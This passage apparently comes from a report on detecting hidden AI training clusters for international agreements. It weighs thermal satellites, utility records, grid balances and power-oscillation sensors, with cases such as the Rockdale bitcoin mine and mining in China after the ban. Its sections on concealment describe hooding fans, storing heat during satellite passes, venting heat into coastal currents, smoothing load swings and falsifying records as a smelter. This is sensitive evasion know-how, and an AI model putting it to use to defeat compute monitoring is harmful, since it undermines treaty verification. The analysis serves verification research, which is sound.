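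The percentage is also a weak guide to mature-node chips, because Epoch AI calculates it from estimated chip sales, which would not include chips from a secret fab. The database could reach 100% coverage and still omit every cluster built from such chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough limit on the size of the largest possible hidden cluster has the same weakness. They start from the 20.2 million AI chips known to exist, subtract those with a traceable owner, and get roughly a million unaccounted for. Chips that a state made in secret would not be included in the 20.2 million.

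Epoch AI considers large chillers hard to hide, but the Federation of American Scientists doubts that it is feasible to identify even the largest data centers without already knowing where they are, because the buildings may look too generic. That doubt seems justified for researchers who buy images one at a time, but less so for an intelligence agency that can photograph a whole country repeatedly and investigate every large clearing near a power line. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends satellite images especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites. Such inspections would let an agency tolerate many false alarms.

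A blind search would help settle whether analysts can find data centers from satellite images alone. They could take a region with known data centers, ignore all news and company statements, and count how many they find. Epoch AI's search of Madison County was fairly close to this, but its analysts already knew the county, the owner and what the owner's buildings looked like.

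## Can thermal imaging pick out the site?

Thermal satellite images can often confirm that a known industrial site is running, but no one has publicly shown that they can find an unknown data center. A cluster cannot avoid giving off heat, but its cooling system transfers nearly all of it to moving air or water, and a thermal satellite measures the temperature of surfaces.

### What the satellite sees

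Every surface gives off infrared light, and it gives off more as it gets warmer. Each square meter radiates

power = ε × σ × T⁴

where T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10^-8, and ε is the emissivity, a number from 0 to 1 that compares the surface with a perfect emitter. Soil, plants, water and concrete have emissivities above 0.9. At 20°C they give off about 400 watts per square meter, and each extra degree adds 5 or 6 watts. The satellite's detector records part of this light, and software works back to the temperature.

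The software can underestimate the temperature of bare metal, because the metal emits little infrared light and reflects the cold sky. eoPortal's *HotSat / SatVu* shows the effect in pictures from a test flight of a thermal camera over northwest England. Two buildings at an oil refinery and what are probably metal roofs near the docks at Birkenhead appear as black rectangles. A bare steel roof at 20°C can look more than 20°C colder than it is. Paint removes most of the effect, so the builder can choose how warm a roof appears.

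Warm air hardly shows up in thermal satellite images. To image the ground, the satellites use wavelengths that pass through air, and air gives off very little light at those wavelengths. An air-cooled V100 cluster could blow out 94,000 cubic meters of warm air a second, but a satellite would mainly detect the fans and metal fins that the air had passed. A cooling tower's heat is hard to detect for a different reason: evaporation stores it in water vapor, which releases it only when it condenses, possibly far downwind.

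Very little heat escapes through a well-insulated roof. Suppose the air beneath it is at 35°C, the air outside is at 5°C, and the roof passes 0.3 watts per square meter for each degree of difference, a reasonable value for modern insulation. The roof then loses 9 watts per square meter, which warms its outer surface by about half a degree. Even if all 700,000 square meters of the V100 cluster's floor space lay directly under such a roof, about 6 MW of its 1,700 MW of heat would escape that way. An uninsulated sheet-metal roof could be 10°C warmer than the outdoor air in the same conditions.

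### How 1.7 GW compares with sunlight

Clear midday sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter. The table spreads the V100 cluster's heat over areas of different sizes.

| Area | Heat from the cluster (watts per square meter) | Share of midday sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometer | 1,700 | 170% |
| 1.7 square kilometers (the cluster at the density planned for Sines) | 1,000 | 100% |
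| 10 square kilometers | 170 | 17% |
| 64 square kilometers (everything within 4.5 km) | 27 | 3% |
| 314 square kilometers (everything within 10 km) | 5 | 0.5% |

The top rows make the site look easier to spot than it would be, because cooling keeps the roofs and pavement of a working data center close to the temperature of their surroundings. If all 1.7 GW instead had to leave as radiation from one square kilometer of ground, the ground would reach about 170°C.

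A clear winter night is the best time to photograph a training cluster, because the cluster gives off as much heat at midnight as at noon, while the temperature differences caused by sunlight shrink after sunset. At noon, a dark roof can be 20°C or 30°C hotter than an irrigated field beside it, so a few extra degrees on a chiller are easy to overlook. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) notes that surface and air temperatures follow each other more closely at night but can differ widely by day, especially in cities and on bare ground.

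### Which sensors are working?

| Sensor | Pixel width | Temperature sensitivity | Revisit time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | A few tenths of a degree or better | 8 days for the pair | In service in 2025 |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | A few tenths of a degree or better | About 4 days | Working in 2026 |
| SatVu's HotSat-2 and HotSat-3 | 3.5 m | Not given | Up to 20 times a day planned, with ten satellites | HotSat-2 in commercial use, HotSat-3 sending first images |

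Landsat, a long-running American program, provides free images of the whole planet. Its daytime passes come at about 10 a.m. local solar time, according to *From physical surfaces to human-centric heat stress* (2026), when the sun has already been heating the ground for hours. ECOSTRESS, a NASA instrument on the International Space Station, passes over at varying hours, including at night. NASA's *Welcome to ECOSTRESS* lists more than 670,000 images since 2018. The agency released a new version of the basic data in August, according to *ECOSTRESS Version 3 Level 1 Data Products Released* (2026). The station never flies north of about 52°, so ECOSTRESS can't see western Norway's fjords or most of Russia.

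SatVu, a British company, sells much sharper images. Its chief executive told The National (2026) that its cameras are 30 times more powerful than Landsat's: "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building." The factor of 30 fits the ratio of the pixel widths, and one Landsat pixel covers as much ground as about 800 of SatVu's.

Commercial images this sharp are still new, and for two years no one could buy fresh ones. HotSat-1 went up in June 2023 and failed that December. Its replacement, HotSat-2, launched on March 30, 2026 and entered commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). HotSat-3 had returned its first pictures by early December, according to SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026). Frequent coverage is still only planned, and Payload's *SatVu Positions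 Thermal Imaging as the Missing EO Layer* describes a plan for ten satellites. A competitor, Hydrosat, is developing sharp thermal cameras for governments' intelligence work, according to Faleti's *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (2026). Intelligence agencies may already have better sensors.

HotSat-2's orbit suits this job. It crosses the equator northbound at noon, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* entry, so it crosses southbound at midnight.

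Larger pixels make cooling equipment harder to detect because they average its warmth with that of the cooler ground around it. Suppose the V100 cluster's 31,000 square meters of air openings all face upward and the parts visible inside them are 15°C warmer than the ground. In a SatVu image, the openings would fill about 2,600 pixels, and even a sensor with poor sensitivity could detect the difference. In a Landsat image, openings spread evenly over a 170-hectare site would take up under 2% of each pixel and raise its average temperature by less than 0.3°C. The increase would be larger in some pixels if the builder crowded the equipment onto a few roofs. A 10 MW site would have only about 180 square meters of openings, enough to fill about 15 SatVu pixels.

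These numbers assume that the warm parts are visible from above. A mature-node cluster could show far less heat if it vented its air through the walls, which its low-density racks would allow.

### The bitcoin mine at Rockdale

The best public example of a sharp thermal image of a large computing site shows a bitcoin mine at Rockdale, Texas. SatVu (2025) released the image in December 2025 without naming the mine's owner. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, an article on Space.com, notes that Riot Platforms' mine is in Rockdale and uses 700 MW, about two fifths of what the V100 cluster would draw.

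At 3.5 meters per pixel, the image shows warm rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards. Other parts of the campus are cool, and SatVu concludes that they were not in use. An ordinary photograph would show the same buildings but might not show which were running.

The Rockdale image is little evidence that thermal imaging can find an unknown site, though, because SatVu knew where to point the camera. The site was already famous for its electricity use. SatVu's announcement gives no temperatures or power estimate, and it doesn't compare the image with the owner's records of which halls were on, so outsiders can't check the interpretation. It also describes the image as showing activity in near real time, although the Space.com article concludes that HotSat-1 most likely took it in 2023.

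An analyst also can't tell a bitcoin mine from a training cluster in a thermal image, since both run day and night and turn all their electricity into heat.

### Do data centers warm the land around them?

*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) reports that the land surface warmed by about 2°C on average when an AI data center began operating, and that the effect reached as far as 10 km. If a data center warmed such a wide area, free, coarse temperature maps would reveal it without the need for sharp images.

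They started with a database of more than 11,000 data center locations and kept the 8,472 outside dense urban areas. After cleaning the data, they had 6,733 data points. Surface temperatures came from a NASA satellite record for 2004 to 2024, with pixels 500 meters wide. For each site they calculated

warming = temperature in the opening month − average temperature over the previous k months

after removing the seasons. With k set to 60 months, the average was 2.07°C, and the results ranged from 0.3°C to 9.1°C. Changing k to 12 or 120 months made almost no difference. The warming was still 1°C at a distance of 4.5 km and fell to 30% of its central value within 7 km.

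Waste heat may not have caused this. The method compares each site only with its own past, not with similar places where nobody built a data center, and it doesn't separate day from night. The Uptime Institute also notes that the paper only implies that heat from the cooling systems is responsible.

Most of the sites also use too little power to explain the warming. The land within 4.5 km of a site covers 64 square kilometers, and warming it by 1°C makes it radiate over 350 MW more, before counting the heat that wind carries off. By the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the world has at most 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. If so, more than 80% of the 8,472 sites are no larger than 10 MW and could supply at most about 1/35 of that heat.

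The regional examples are even harder to believe. Marinoni and colleagues suggest that data centers might help explain an unusual warming of about 2°C in Aragón, Spain. The region covers about 47,700 square kilometers, so supplying just the extra heat radiated by the warmer surface would take more than 500 GW, over 16 times the capacity of all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025.

The smallest change was a warming of 0.3°C, which is also odd. Weather alone can easily make a month's average a degree cooler than usual, so some of the thousands of sites should have been cooler in their opening month. None were, which suggests that the data processing produced at least part of the result.

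A November 2026 study in *Environmental Research Letters* reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Harper (2026) summarizes it for the journal's publisher in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. The study's lead author, Jiawei Jing, works at the Makuhari Development Corporation. The researchers used 13 years of thermal satellite images to compare 12 data centers near Tokyo with control sites. By day, the ground became 1.8°C to 2.2°C cooler after a data center was built, because its roof reflected more sunlight than the fields it replaced. At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the temperature change directly over the buildings was negligible. Across clusters of data centers several kilometers wide, night warming stayed below 0.3°C.

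In drier and more continental climates, Jing and colleagues found warming at night, but it appeared during construction, before the servers were on. Warehouses and other ordinary buildings had the same effect. The researchers also calculated that the warming claimed earlier would need 6 to 43 times as much heat as the facilities could release.

The Tokyo study has the stronger design because it has control sites and treats day and night separately. But it is small and, apart from the tests in other climates, covers only one area. It also can't rule out a larger effect from a larger site. Nobody had a 1.7 GW data center by 2025, and the V100 cluster would, on paper, give off enough heat to warm everything within 4.5 km by a degree. That warming would require the heat to go into the ground, but cooling equipment releases it into moving air. In the Tokyo study, even the air near concentrated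 vents was less than 1°C warmer than normal, and only within a few hundred meters.

The dispute affects whether coarse maps are useful for detection. If Marinoni and colleagues were right, an analyst could scan free data for patches of land that suddenly became 2°C warmer, though each patch would be up to 20 km across and many would have other causes. Jing and colleagues seem much more likely to be right, and in that case there would be no such patch. A new data center would look like a new warehouse by day and be barely warmer at night, so an analyst would have to look for the cooling equipment.

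### Checking whether a known site is running

Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on this problem for longer. Gaseous diffusion plants enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through a long series of porous barriers, which uses a lot of electricity and heats very large buildings. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, showed that Landsat 5 could detect the warm roofs of these plants, even though its thermal pixels were coarser than today's. They also used old spy satellite photographs to show that images with one-meter resolution would reveal vapor above large cooling towers. They wanted to help confirm that plants declared shut really were shut.

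Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring large enrichment plants using thermal imagery from commercial satellites*, tested the idea on archived Landsat images of the Portsmouth plant in Ohio. He concluded that in clear weather, for most of the year, analysts could very likely tell that a large plant was operating. They might also notice that one building had shut down by comparing its roof temperature with its neighbors', but he couldn't confirm this with his data.

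A data center's roof should be a weaker sign than its cooling equipment and transformers, because the cooling system removes most of the heat before it reaches the roof. A large transformer turns roughly half a percent of the power passing through it into heat, so the V100 cluster's transformers would give off about 8 MW, concentrated in a few machines that run well above air temperature. These machines get hotter as the load rises, and a builder who had moved the cooling out of sight would still need them.

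The first images from SatVu's new satellite, HotSat-2, also show known sites. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) reports that HotSat-2 detected a Cuban refinery operating on April 25, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. SatVu published this on May 7, after the announcement, so it was not a blind prediction, but the announcement supports the interpretation. The company also judged from a night image that a gas export plant in Australia was running at half capacity. An image can support such an estimate when an analyst can count the hot units.

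Measuring a site's total power is harder. The heat that air carries away depends on how much the air warms and how fast it flows, and a satellite can measure at best the temperature. Two identical rows of coolers could look equally warm even if one moved twice as much air. An analyst would do better to count the fans in a daylight photograph, then use the thermal image to estimate what share of them were running.

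Thermal images could also help show whether on-site gas turbines are running, because a turbine's exhaust leaves at several hundred degrees and heats the stack. The 2025 flight over xAI's site in Memphis found 35 turbines, but the count alone can't establish how many were running. On-site generation also adds waste heat. At 40% efficiency, gas turbines supplying 1.7 GW would bring the total heat to more than 4 GW.

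Members of an agreement could reasonably use thermal images to check whether a data center they already knew about was on, if its cooling equipment or transformers stood in the open. A single image showing a cool site would not prove that the site was out of use, because it could have been between training runs or its owner could have been hiding the heat.

### How an owner could hide the heat

Zhang and von Hippel (2000) wrote in *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants* that satellites could establish whether a large plant was operating, but only "in the absence of significant concealment efforts". Bernstein thought countermeasures were too easy for thermal images to serve as proof on their own. He recommended using the images to trigger inspections and to make routine visits less frequent.

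Some countermeasures are cheap. An owner could put hoods over the fans or blow the exhaust out sideways. Tripling the number of fans could dilute the exhaust until it was only 5°C warmer than the outdoor air instead of 15°C. Clouds block infrared light completely, so a cloudy region would hide the site for long periods at no extra cost.

An owner who knew the satellite's timetable could also store the heat during each pass. Absorbing 1.7 GW for half an hour would take about 73,000 cubic meters of water, or some 29 Olympic swimming pools, warmed by 10°C. A state that had just built 2.6 million chips could afford this, though the transformers would stay hot throughout. The method would stop working well if SatVu reached 20 passes a day, because the owner would be storing heat for ten hours out of every 24 and would need about 70% more cooling capacity to release it in the remaining time.

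Pumping the heat into a lake risks detection. Water has an emissivity close to 1 and a fairly even temperature, and other researchers had used Landsat to detect warm discharges from reactors before Zhang and von Hippel's study. In a closed lake, the heat must eventually leave through the surface. A typical lake loses about 40 watts per square meter for each degree of warming, so 1.7 GW would keep 42 square kilometers of water 1°C above normal. That area covers more than 4,000 Landsat pixels, so the coarse sensor that misses the fans would have a good chance of detecting it. In the open sea, tides and currents could spread the same heat over ten times the area, and the resulting warming of a tenth of a degree would be lost among natural variations. The heat would therefore be hardest to identify off a coast with strong currents, ideally beside a power station that already discharges warm water.

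### Finding a site that no one has reported

Thermal imaging alone is a weak way to find a secret cluster. Low-resolution sensors cover the whole country but probably can't detect the cluster unless it warms a lake. High-resolution sensors can detect it, but somebody has to look through the images. Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), the material for a seminar on Stanford's trial of HotSat-1 images, describes commercial satellites photographing millions of square kilometers a day, while one analyst can review about 100. If that is a day's work, one analyst would need 96,000 working days to go through China once.

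Software could do much of the sorting, and it wouldn't have to recognize anything as subtle as weapons work. But a program that flagged everything warm at midnight would also return a country's many other hot industrial sites, including steel mills, glassworks, refineries and power stations. The Stanford trial's success was more modest. Its analysts judged that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operating, but they already knew where it was.

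Thermal images could be much more useful for checking sites already picked out in daylight photographs. Analysts could list large buildings with heavy power lines and no obvious purpose, then see which of them give off heat on a winter night. The North zone at Huawei's Horinger campus would be a good one to check. Cottier and Bye left it out of their estimate because it lacked cooling towers, but warm vents and transformers there at midnight would be a reason to re-examine it.

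## Would utility records or grid measurements reveal the load?

The utility that supplies a site can measure the power it draws, usually to within half a percent, because it bills by the kilowatt-hour. A satellite can photograph the site's transformers but can't measure the power flowing through them. Anyone allowed to read an honest utility's records could quickly find a cluster drawing hundreds of megawatts. But a government hiding such a cluster would probably own the utility, or could at least tell it what to record. Other countries could therefore use the records only if a treaty gave them access, an insider leaked them or a spy stole them.

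### Which records exist, and who can read them

A large site generates paperwork well before it draws any power. The builder has to apply for a grid connection, and planners have to check that the lines can carry the load. If the site will have its own generators, it also needs fuel and, in most countries, an air pollution permit.

| Record | What it reveals | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
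| Connection request | Location, size, start date, sometimes the use | Utilities and grid planners hold it, mostly in confidence | State-owned grid companies hold it, closed to outsiders |
| Meter data | Power drawn, often every 15 minutes or hour | Utilities hold it, and investigators need legal authority | State-owned grid companies hold it, closed to outsiders |
| Air permit | Number, type and size of turbines and generators | State and local agencies publish it | Environmental authorities publish many, but not state secrets |
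| Fuel contract | Energy available for generation on site | Contracts are private, but interstate gas pipelines post daily deliveries | Mostly state-owned suppliers hold it, closed to outsiders |

The connection request gives the earliest warning, sometimes years before a satellite could see a building. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists in detail what the request should contain. It is an alert from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. NERC wants planners to collect a data center's minimum and maximum power by season, its expected growth, the split between IT and cooling, and any generation on site. It also wants them to ask what the site is for, listing AI training, inference and cryptocurrency mining as separate answers.

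Someone with access to a complete file of this kind would have little need for satellite imagery. But NERC protects confidential information, and a company that ignores the alert faces no penalty. NERC also found that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for handling computing loads. The file may therefore be incomplete even in a country with no reason to hide its data centers.

An outsider is most likely to see the air permit. American agencies publish these permits because neighbors have a right to object, and a permit for gas turbines gives a good idea of how much power the owner expects to need. A permit can still understate what is on the site, as xAI's unpermitted turbines in Memphis showed. China also publishes many environmental assessments, but a government could classify a secret cluster's permit or describe the site as something else. If analysts saw a large power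 plant that appeared in no public record, they would have a reason to look harder.

Wasil and colleagues list two ways to monitor a country's energy use for treaty purposes: obtaining its grid data through espionage, or measuring the grid with devices. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. Stolen records have an advantage over records a government hands over, because officials may not have prepared the stolen ones for foreign readers.

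A treaty that gave inspectors access to records would also have to deal with forgeries. Altering one site's bill would be easy, but the substation that feeds the site and the line that feeds the substation also have meters, and the readings have to add up. A forger would have to change all of them consistently for months. Inspectors could avoid most of this problem by installing their own meters at substations.

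### What utilities learned from illegal miners

Cryptocurrency miners have already tried to hide large computing loads from grid companies. Some steal power or break local rules, so utilities have had good reason to look for them.

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) describes several cases of electricity data being used to look for hidden loads. In 2018 the utility in Chelan County, Washington, found unauthorized cryptocurrency mines in homes by looking for sustained spikes in electricity use. In Russia, a flat that uses more than 30–40% of its building's electricity can expect an inspection. Malaysia's national utility used smart meters to find 5,133 cases of electricity theft between 2021 and 2025, though not all of the thieves were miners. Sacramento's utility, which was looking for cannabis growers, gave police lists of customers whose electricity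 use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts.

Ordinary billing data was enough to find these loads, which were thousands of times smaller than those of the clusters considered here. Parshall adds that how a load varies over the day can be as revealing as its size. Most businesses use far less power at night, so their average load is about half their peak, while a training cluster's average stays close to its peak. In one sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month.

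That test works less well for very large loads, because big industrial plants often run around the clock too. But there are few such plants to check. Parshall estimates that about fifty American industrial sites draw an average of 150 MW or more. They are refineries, steel mills, smelters and other plants in well-documented industries, and an American utility would know all of them.

All these utilities wanted to find the load. When a state hides a cluster, the utility helps hide it, so these cases show only what inspectors could do with full access to honest data.

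### Mining in China after the ban

China's experience is more relevant, because the government banned an industry that used gigawatts and much of it carried on. China had as much as 75% of the world's Bitcoin mining in September 2019 and 46% in April 2021, according to Fortune (2021). After the ban that June, its reported share fell to zero in July and August. It was back at 22% in September, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), and 21% in January 2022.

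Cambridge measures mining by hashrate, the number of guesses mining machines make per second, and doesn't convert China's share into megawatts. Machines in use in 2021 needed roughly 30 to 100 joules per trillion guesses, depending on their age. China's September hashrate was 30.47 million trillion guesses per second, which implies roughly 0.9 to 3 GW. The V100 cluster, at 1.7 GW, is near the middle of that range.

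Bitcoin mining in China seems to have continued despite the ban. Four years after the ban, the mining company Luxor estimated that China had 14% of the world's hashrate, or 145 million trillion guesses a second, according to Bitcoin News. Newer machines use perhaps 15 to 30 joules per trillion guesses, so mining at that rate would take 2 to 4 GW.

Both estimates of China's share could be far off. Cambridge gets its data from mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. The pools infer a miner's location from an internet address, which the miner can fake. Germany and Ireland, for example, have noticeable reported shares, but Cambridge knows of no large mines in either. Cambridge also doubts that miners could have built gigawatts of hidden sites in one month. More likely, many of them never stopped, hid by using foreign addresses during the summer, and then grew confident enough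 to use Chinese ones again.

If so, a gigawatt or more of banned computing kept running in a country whose government metered electricity use and wanted to stop it. Cambridge says the miners relied on off-grid electricity and small, widely scattered sites, neither of which would help hide a single 1.7 GW cluster. It is also impossible to tell from the figures whether grid companies failed to notice the mines or local officials knew about them and let them run.

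How the resumed mining was discovered may matter more for a treaty. The Cambridge researchers detected it from the internet addresses of machines that had to contact a mining pool to earn money, not from electricity figures. A secret training cluster does not need to contact anyone abroad.

### How large are these loads for a national grid?

The next table compares three of the clusters from the power estimates above with the average output of several grids. Annual generation figures are rounded, and the figure for an average Chinese province is one thirty-first of the national total.

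| Compared with | Average power | 0.36 GW (B200 design at 12nm) | 1.7 GW (V100) | 10 GW (P100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1,150 GW | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.9% |
| United States | 500 GW | 0.07% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Average Chinese province | 37 GW | 1% | 5% | 27% |
| Kazakhstan | 13 GW | 3% | 13% | 77% |
| Singapore | 6.5 GW | 6% | 26% | 154% |
| Large aluminum smelter | 1.6 GW | 23% | 106% | 625% |

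The smelter in the last row makes a million tonnes of aluminum a year, at about 14 megawatt-hours per tonne, and a few smelters are larger. China makes more than 40 million tonnes a year, so the V100 cluster would use about as much electricity as one fortieth of the country's aluminum industry. A smelter also runs day and night at nearly constant power, which would make it convenient to list the cluster as a smelter in falsified records. A good photograph would expose the false entry, since a real smelter has very long halls and needs regular deliveries of alumina.

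In principle, an analyst could look for the cluster in the national energy balance:

generation + imports = recorded consumption + exports + losses

If nobody records the cluster's consumption, it is counted as grid losses, which for most national grids are several percent of generation. China's losses are around 50 GW. The V100 cluster's 1.7 GW would raise them by about 3%, which is easily within the uncertainty of the statistics. Growth in demand would also hide the load, since Chinese demand has recently grown by about 5% a year, or 1.7 GW every eleven days.

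Wasil and colleagues mention a similar comparison, in which economists set China's reported economic growth against its energy use and suggested that the growth was exaggerated. But this method works only when the discrepancy is large, and a gap of 0.15% would be too small to be evidence of anything. A government could also make the totals match by adding the missing power to an ordinary category, such as the chemical industry.

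In a small country the same load would be hard to miss. A 1.7 GW cluster in Singapore, which has its own fabs, would take a quarter of the country's electricity, and the government would have to build power stations or ration supply. Kazakhstan had a comparable load by October 2021, after miners leaving China helped push its hashrate to 27 million trillion guesses a second, or 0.8 to 2.7 GW on the same conversion. Repeated power cuts toward the end of the year made the shortage obvious without sensitive instruments, though the mines may not have been its only cause. The government raised taxes on miners and began closing unregistered mines.

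The 10 GW cluster would strain even a Chinese province. The 0.36 GW cluster would be barely noticeable in the statistics of one.

### Smaller balances work better

The energy balance becomes useful when applied to a small piece of the grid. Power flows from a transmission line to a substation, then to local lines called feeders, and then to customers. At each level, the readings from the meters below should add up to the reading from the meter above, minus a small loss. If they don't, someone in that branch is using power without paying for it.

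BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, used this method against cannabis growers who were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. It compared readings from about 9,000 devices to estimate where the power was going and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%, according to Parshall. He estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing some 20–40 kilowatts. The theft averaged about 97 MW, less than a tenth of a percent of China's output, but the utility could detect it by checking one branch at a time.

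On the Caltech campus, ordinary daytime changes at a substation meter carrying about 1 megawatt were 30–53 kilowatts, enough to hide a 26-kilowatt cluster switching on. When Parshall subtracted the readings of downstream meters, the remaining noise was only 3.6–5.3 kilowatts, so the cluster would stand out.

Detecting a 1.7 GW load would not require such subtle methods. The load would probably take up several high-voltage lines, and an inspector who could read the substation meters would see it at once. But Parshall assumes a country is looking for hidden computing on its own grid, with meters it can trust. A foreign analyst with no access to the substation has only the national electricity balance, in which the cluster would not stand out.

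### Why training makes power swing

Sensors can also look for the rhythm of a load. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe a problem that Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia have met in large training runs. Training proceeds in short steps, and in each one:

1. Every chip works on its own share of the data, close to full power.
2. The chips exchange their results, and most of their arithmetic circuits wait. Power can fall almost to the idle level.
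3. When the exchange is complete, all the chips start the next step together.

The chips in a training cluster raise and lower their power draw together, so the total load swings. In an ordinary data center, the total stays fairly smooth because thousands of unrelated tasks draw more or less power at different times. In readings from racks of H100s, most of the variation in power draw was at 0.2 to 3 cycles per second. Across a large cluster, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

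*Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou et al., 2026) models a load that moves between 50% and 100% of its rating once a second, and cites reports of deeper swings. The V100 cluster's chips have a combined rating of about 0.8 GW. If they all dropped to half power at once, the site's load would fall by about 0.4 GW and recover a second or so later. Short peaks may also exceed the rating. The head of a company that sells equipment to control these swings, who has a commercial interest in the problem, told Fortune (2026) that a 1 GW site might use 1.5 GW for a split second.

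Grid operators worry about this because generators in different regions naturally oscillate against each other, usually less than once a second. A load that swings at the same rate can amplify the motion. NERC issued its alert after seeing large loads drop off and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). NERC asks grid companies to install fast recorders at data centers, but the companies already know about these sites.

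### Could distant sensors find the source?

Grid companies have thousands of sensors that record voltage and current many times a second against a common clock. Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, has already used them to trace a power swing to one customer. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) investigated swings of 10–15 MW that Dominion noticed on a line in July 2025. A nearby line had just gone out of service, so at first the swings seemed to show that the grid had become unstable.

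The engineers broke the signal into its frequencies and found a peak at 0.4 cycles a second. By comparing the strength of that peak on the surrounding lines and the relative timing of power and voltage, they traced it to one of two connections to a 100 MW data center. The oscillation was already present before the outage, which only shifted more of it onto a single line.

This is the best field evidence that grid sensors can locate a data center's swings, but Dominion had an easy case, with one sensor at the data center's substation and others at neighboring substations. Farther out, the swing split among several lines and transformers, and the nearest power plant showed no noticeable response, so a foreign observer hundreds of kilometers away would have recorded nothing useful.

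A 0.4 GW swing would be about thirty times larger and might travel much further. In January 2019 a faulty power plant in Florida caused swings of about 200 MW, and instruments as far away as New England recorded them, as Choukse and colleagues recount. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) also reports simulations showing that AI data centers could set off oscillations across large regions. In both cases, the effect depends on how close the swing's frequency is to one of the grid's natural frequencies. If a state saw that its cluster was disturbing generators across half the country, it would change the training schedule to protect its own grid.

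The sensors would not be hard to place, because a plug-in recorder can read a grid's frequency from any wall socket connected to it. The University of Tennessee has run a network of these recorders for years, and an embassy could run one without asking anyone. A recorder might also detect a large cluster stopping abruptly. In July 2024 a fault in Northern Virginia made about 1.5 GW of data center load switch to backup power at once, and a sudden loss on that scale shifts the frequency of the whole grid. But a careful operator could reduce the load gradually, and faults on big lines cause similar jumps in frequency.

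No one has publicly shown that distant grid sensors can find a data center whose location the researchers didn't already know. Methods exist for tracing oscillations to their source, but Krajacic and colleagues see no need to apply them to AI data centers because they assume the locations are known. A search would also pick up smelters and arc furnaces, which have caused such oscillations for decades. Even a single data center can be hard to track because its frequency can change. Over a year, the main frequency at Dominion's site went from 0.7 to 0.2 to 0.4 cycles a second.

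Standard grid sensors follow slow power swings well but distort fast ones, according to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026). In October 2024, a sensor at a Texas cryptocurrency mine reported a 25 MW swing at 7.5 cycles a second, when the actual swing was 50 MW at about 23 cycles a second. The basic power cycle of AI training is slow enough for these sensors to follow, so a foreign analyst's main problem would be distance from the cluster.

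### Smoothing the swings away

A state could avoid most of this risk with methods that commercial companies are developing anyway. Utilities have begun to limit how much a data center's load may swing. The Texas grid operator proposes that a site should not repeatedly change its load by more than 10 MW within five seconds. The V100 cluster's swing of 0.4 GW would be forty times that limit.

Software can keep the chips drawing power while they wait by giving them useless arithmetic to do. Choukse and colleagues built such a program, and it slowed training by less than 5%. Nvidia's newer chips can also keep their own power draw above a set minimum. In a simulation with the minimum at 90% of rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%, which might be a problem for a state already short of efficient chips.

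Storage wastes much less energy. Suppose the V100 cluster's chips swing between 0.4 and 0.8 GW at Dominion's 0.4 cycles a second. Smoothing the load means absorbing 0.2 GW for 1.25 seconds and then giving it back. That is about 70 kilowatt-hours each time, roughly what one electric car's battery holds, or under 2 kilojoules for each of the 140,000 racks. The regular swings therefore require little storage, but the builder would still have to fit every rack with fast electronics, and starting or stopping the whole run would require far more storage.

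A meter at the site would be much harder to fool than a distant sensor. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes that inspectors attach their own power meter to a data center whose operator claims to be running finished models. The paper's program follows the rhythm of the training steps even when it speeds up and slows down. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide the training, the program recognized at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false alarm rate.

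They then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only one worked at all well, which was to vary the work in each step by large, irregular amounts. Its strongest version concealed training in up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but a full day of data still exposed at least 87% of those runs. In small-scale tests, a model trained this way needed roughly two to nearly four times as much computation to reach the same quality.

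The results look promising, but they come from a mathematical model of a data center, and enough energy storage between the chips and the meter would erase the signal. The method also assumes a known site that inspectors can enter. They could use it to detect that a supposed cloud data center was training a model, but not to locate an unknown site.

### A cluster with its own power plant

A builder can stay out of the grid's records by generating power on site (behind-the-meter power). The utility then receives no connection request and sends no bill, and if the site is fully isolated, swings in its power use don't reach the grid. But the builder has to construct and fuel a power plant.

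Isolated generation is also an awkward way to power a cluster. A Power Magazine commentary that favors batteries says that it is expensive and that the power swings of AI training wear out turbines. A few machines at an isolated site have to absorb swings that hundreds of generators would share on a large grid, so the owner would have a strong reason to install the same storage that hides those swings.

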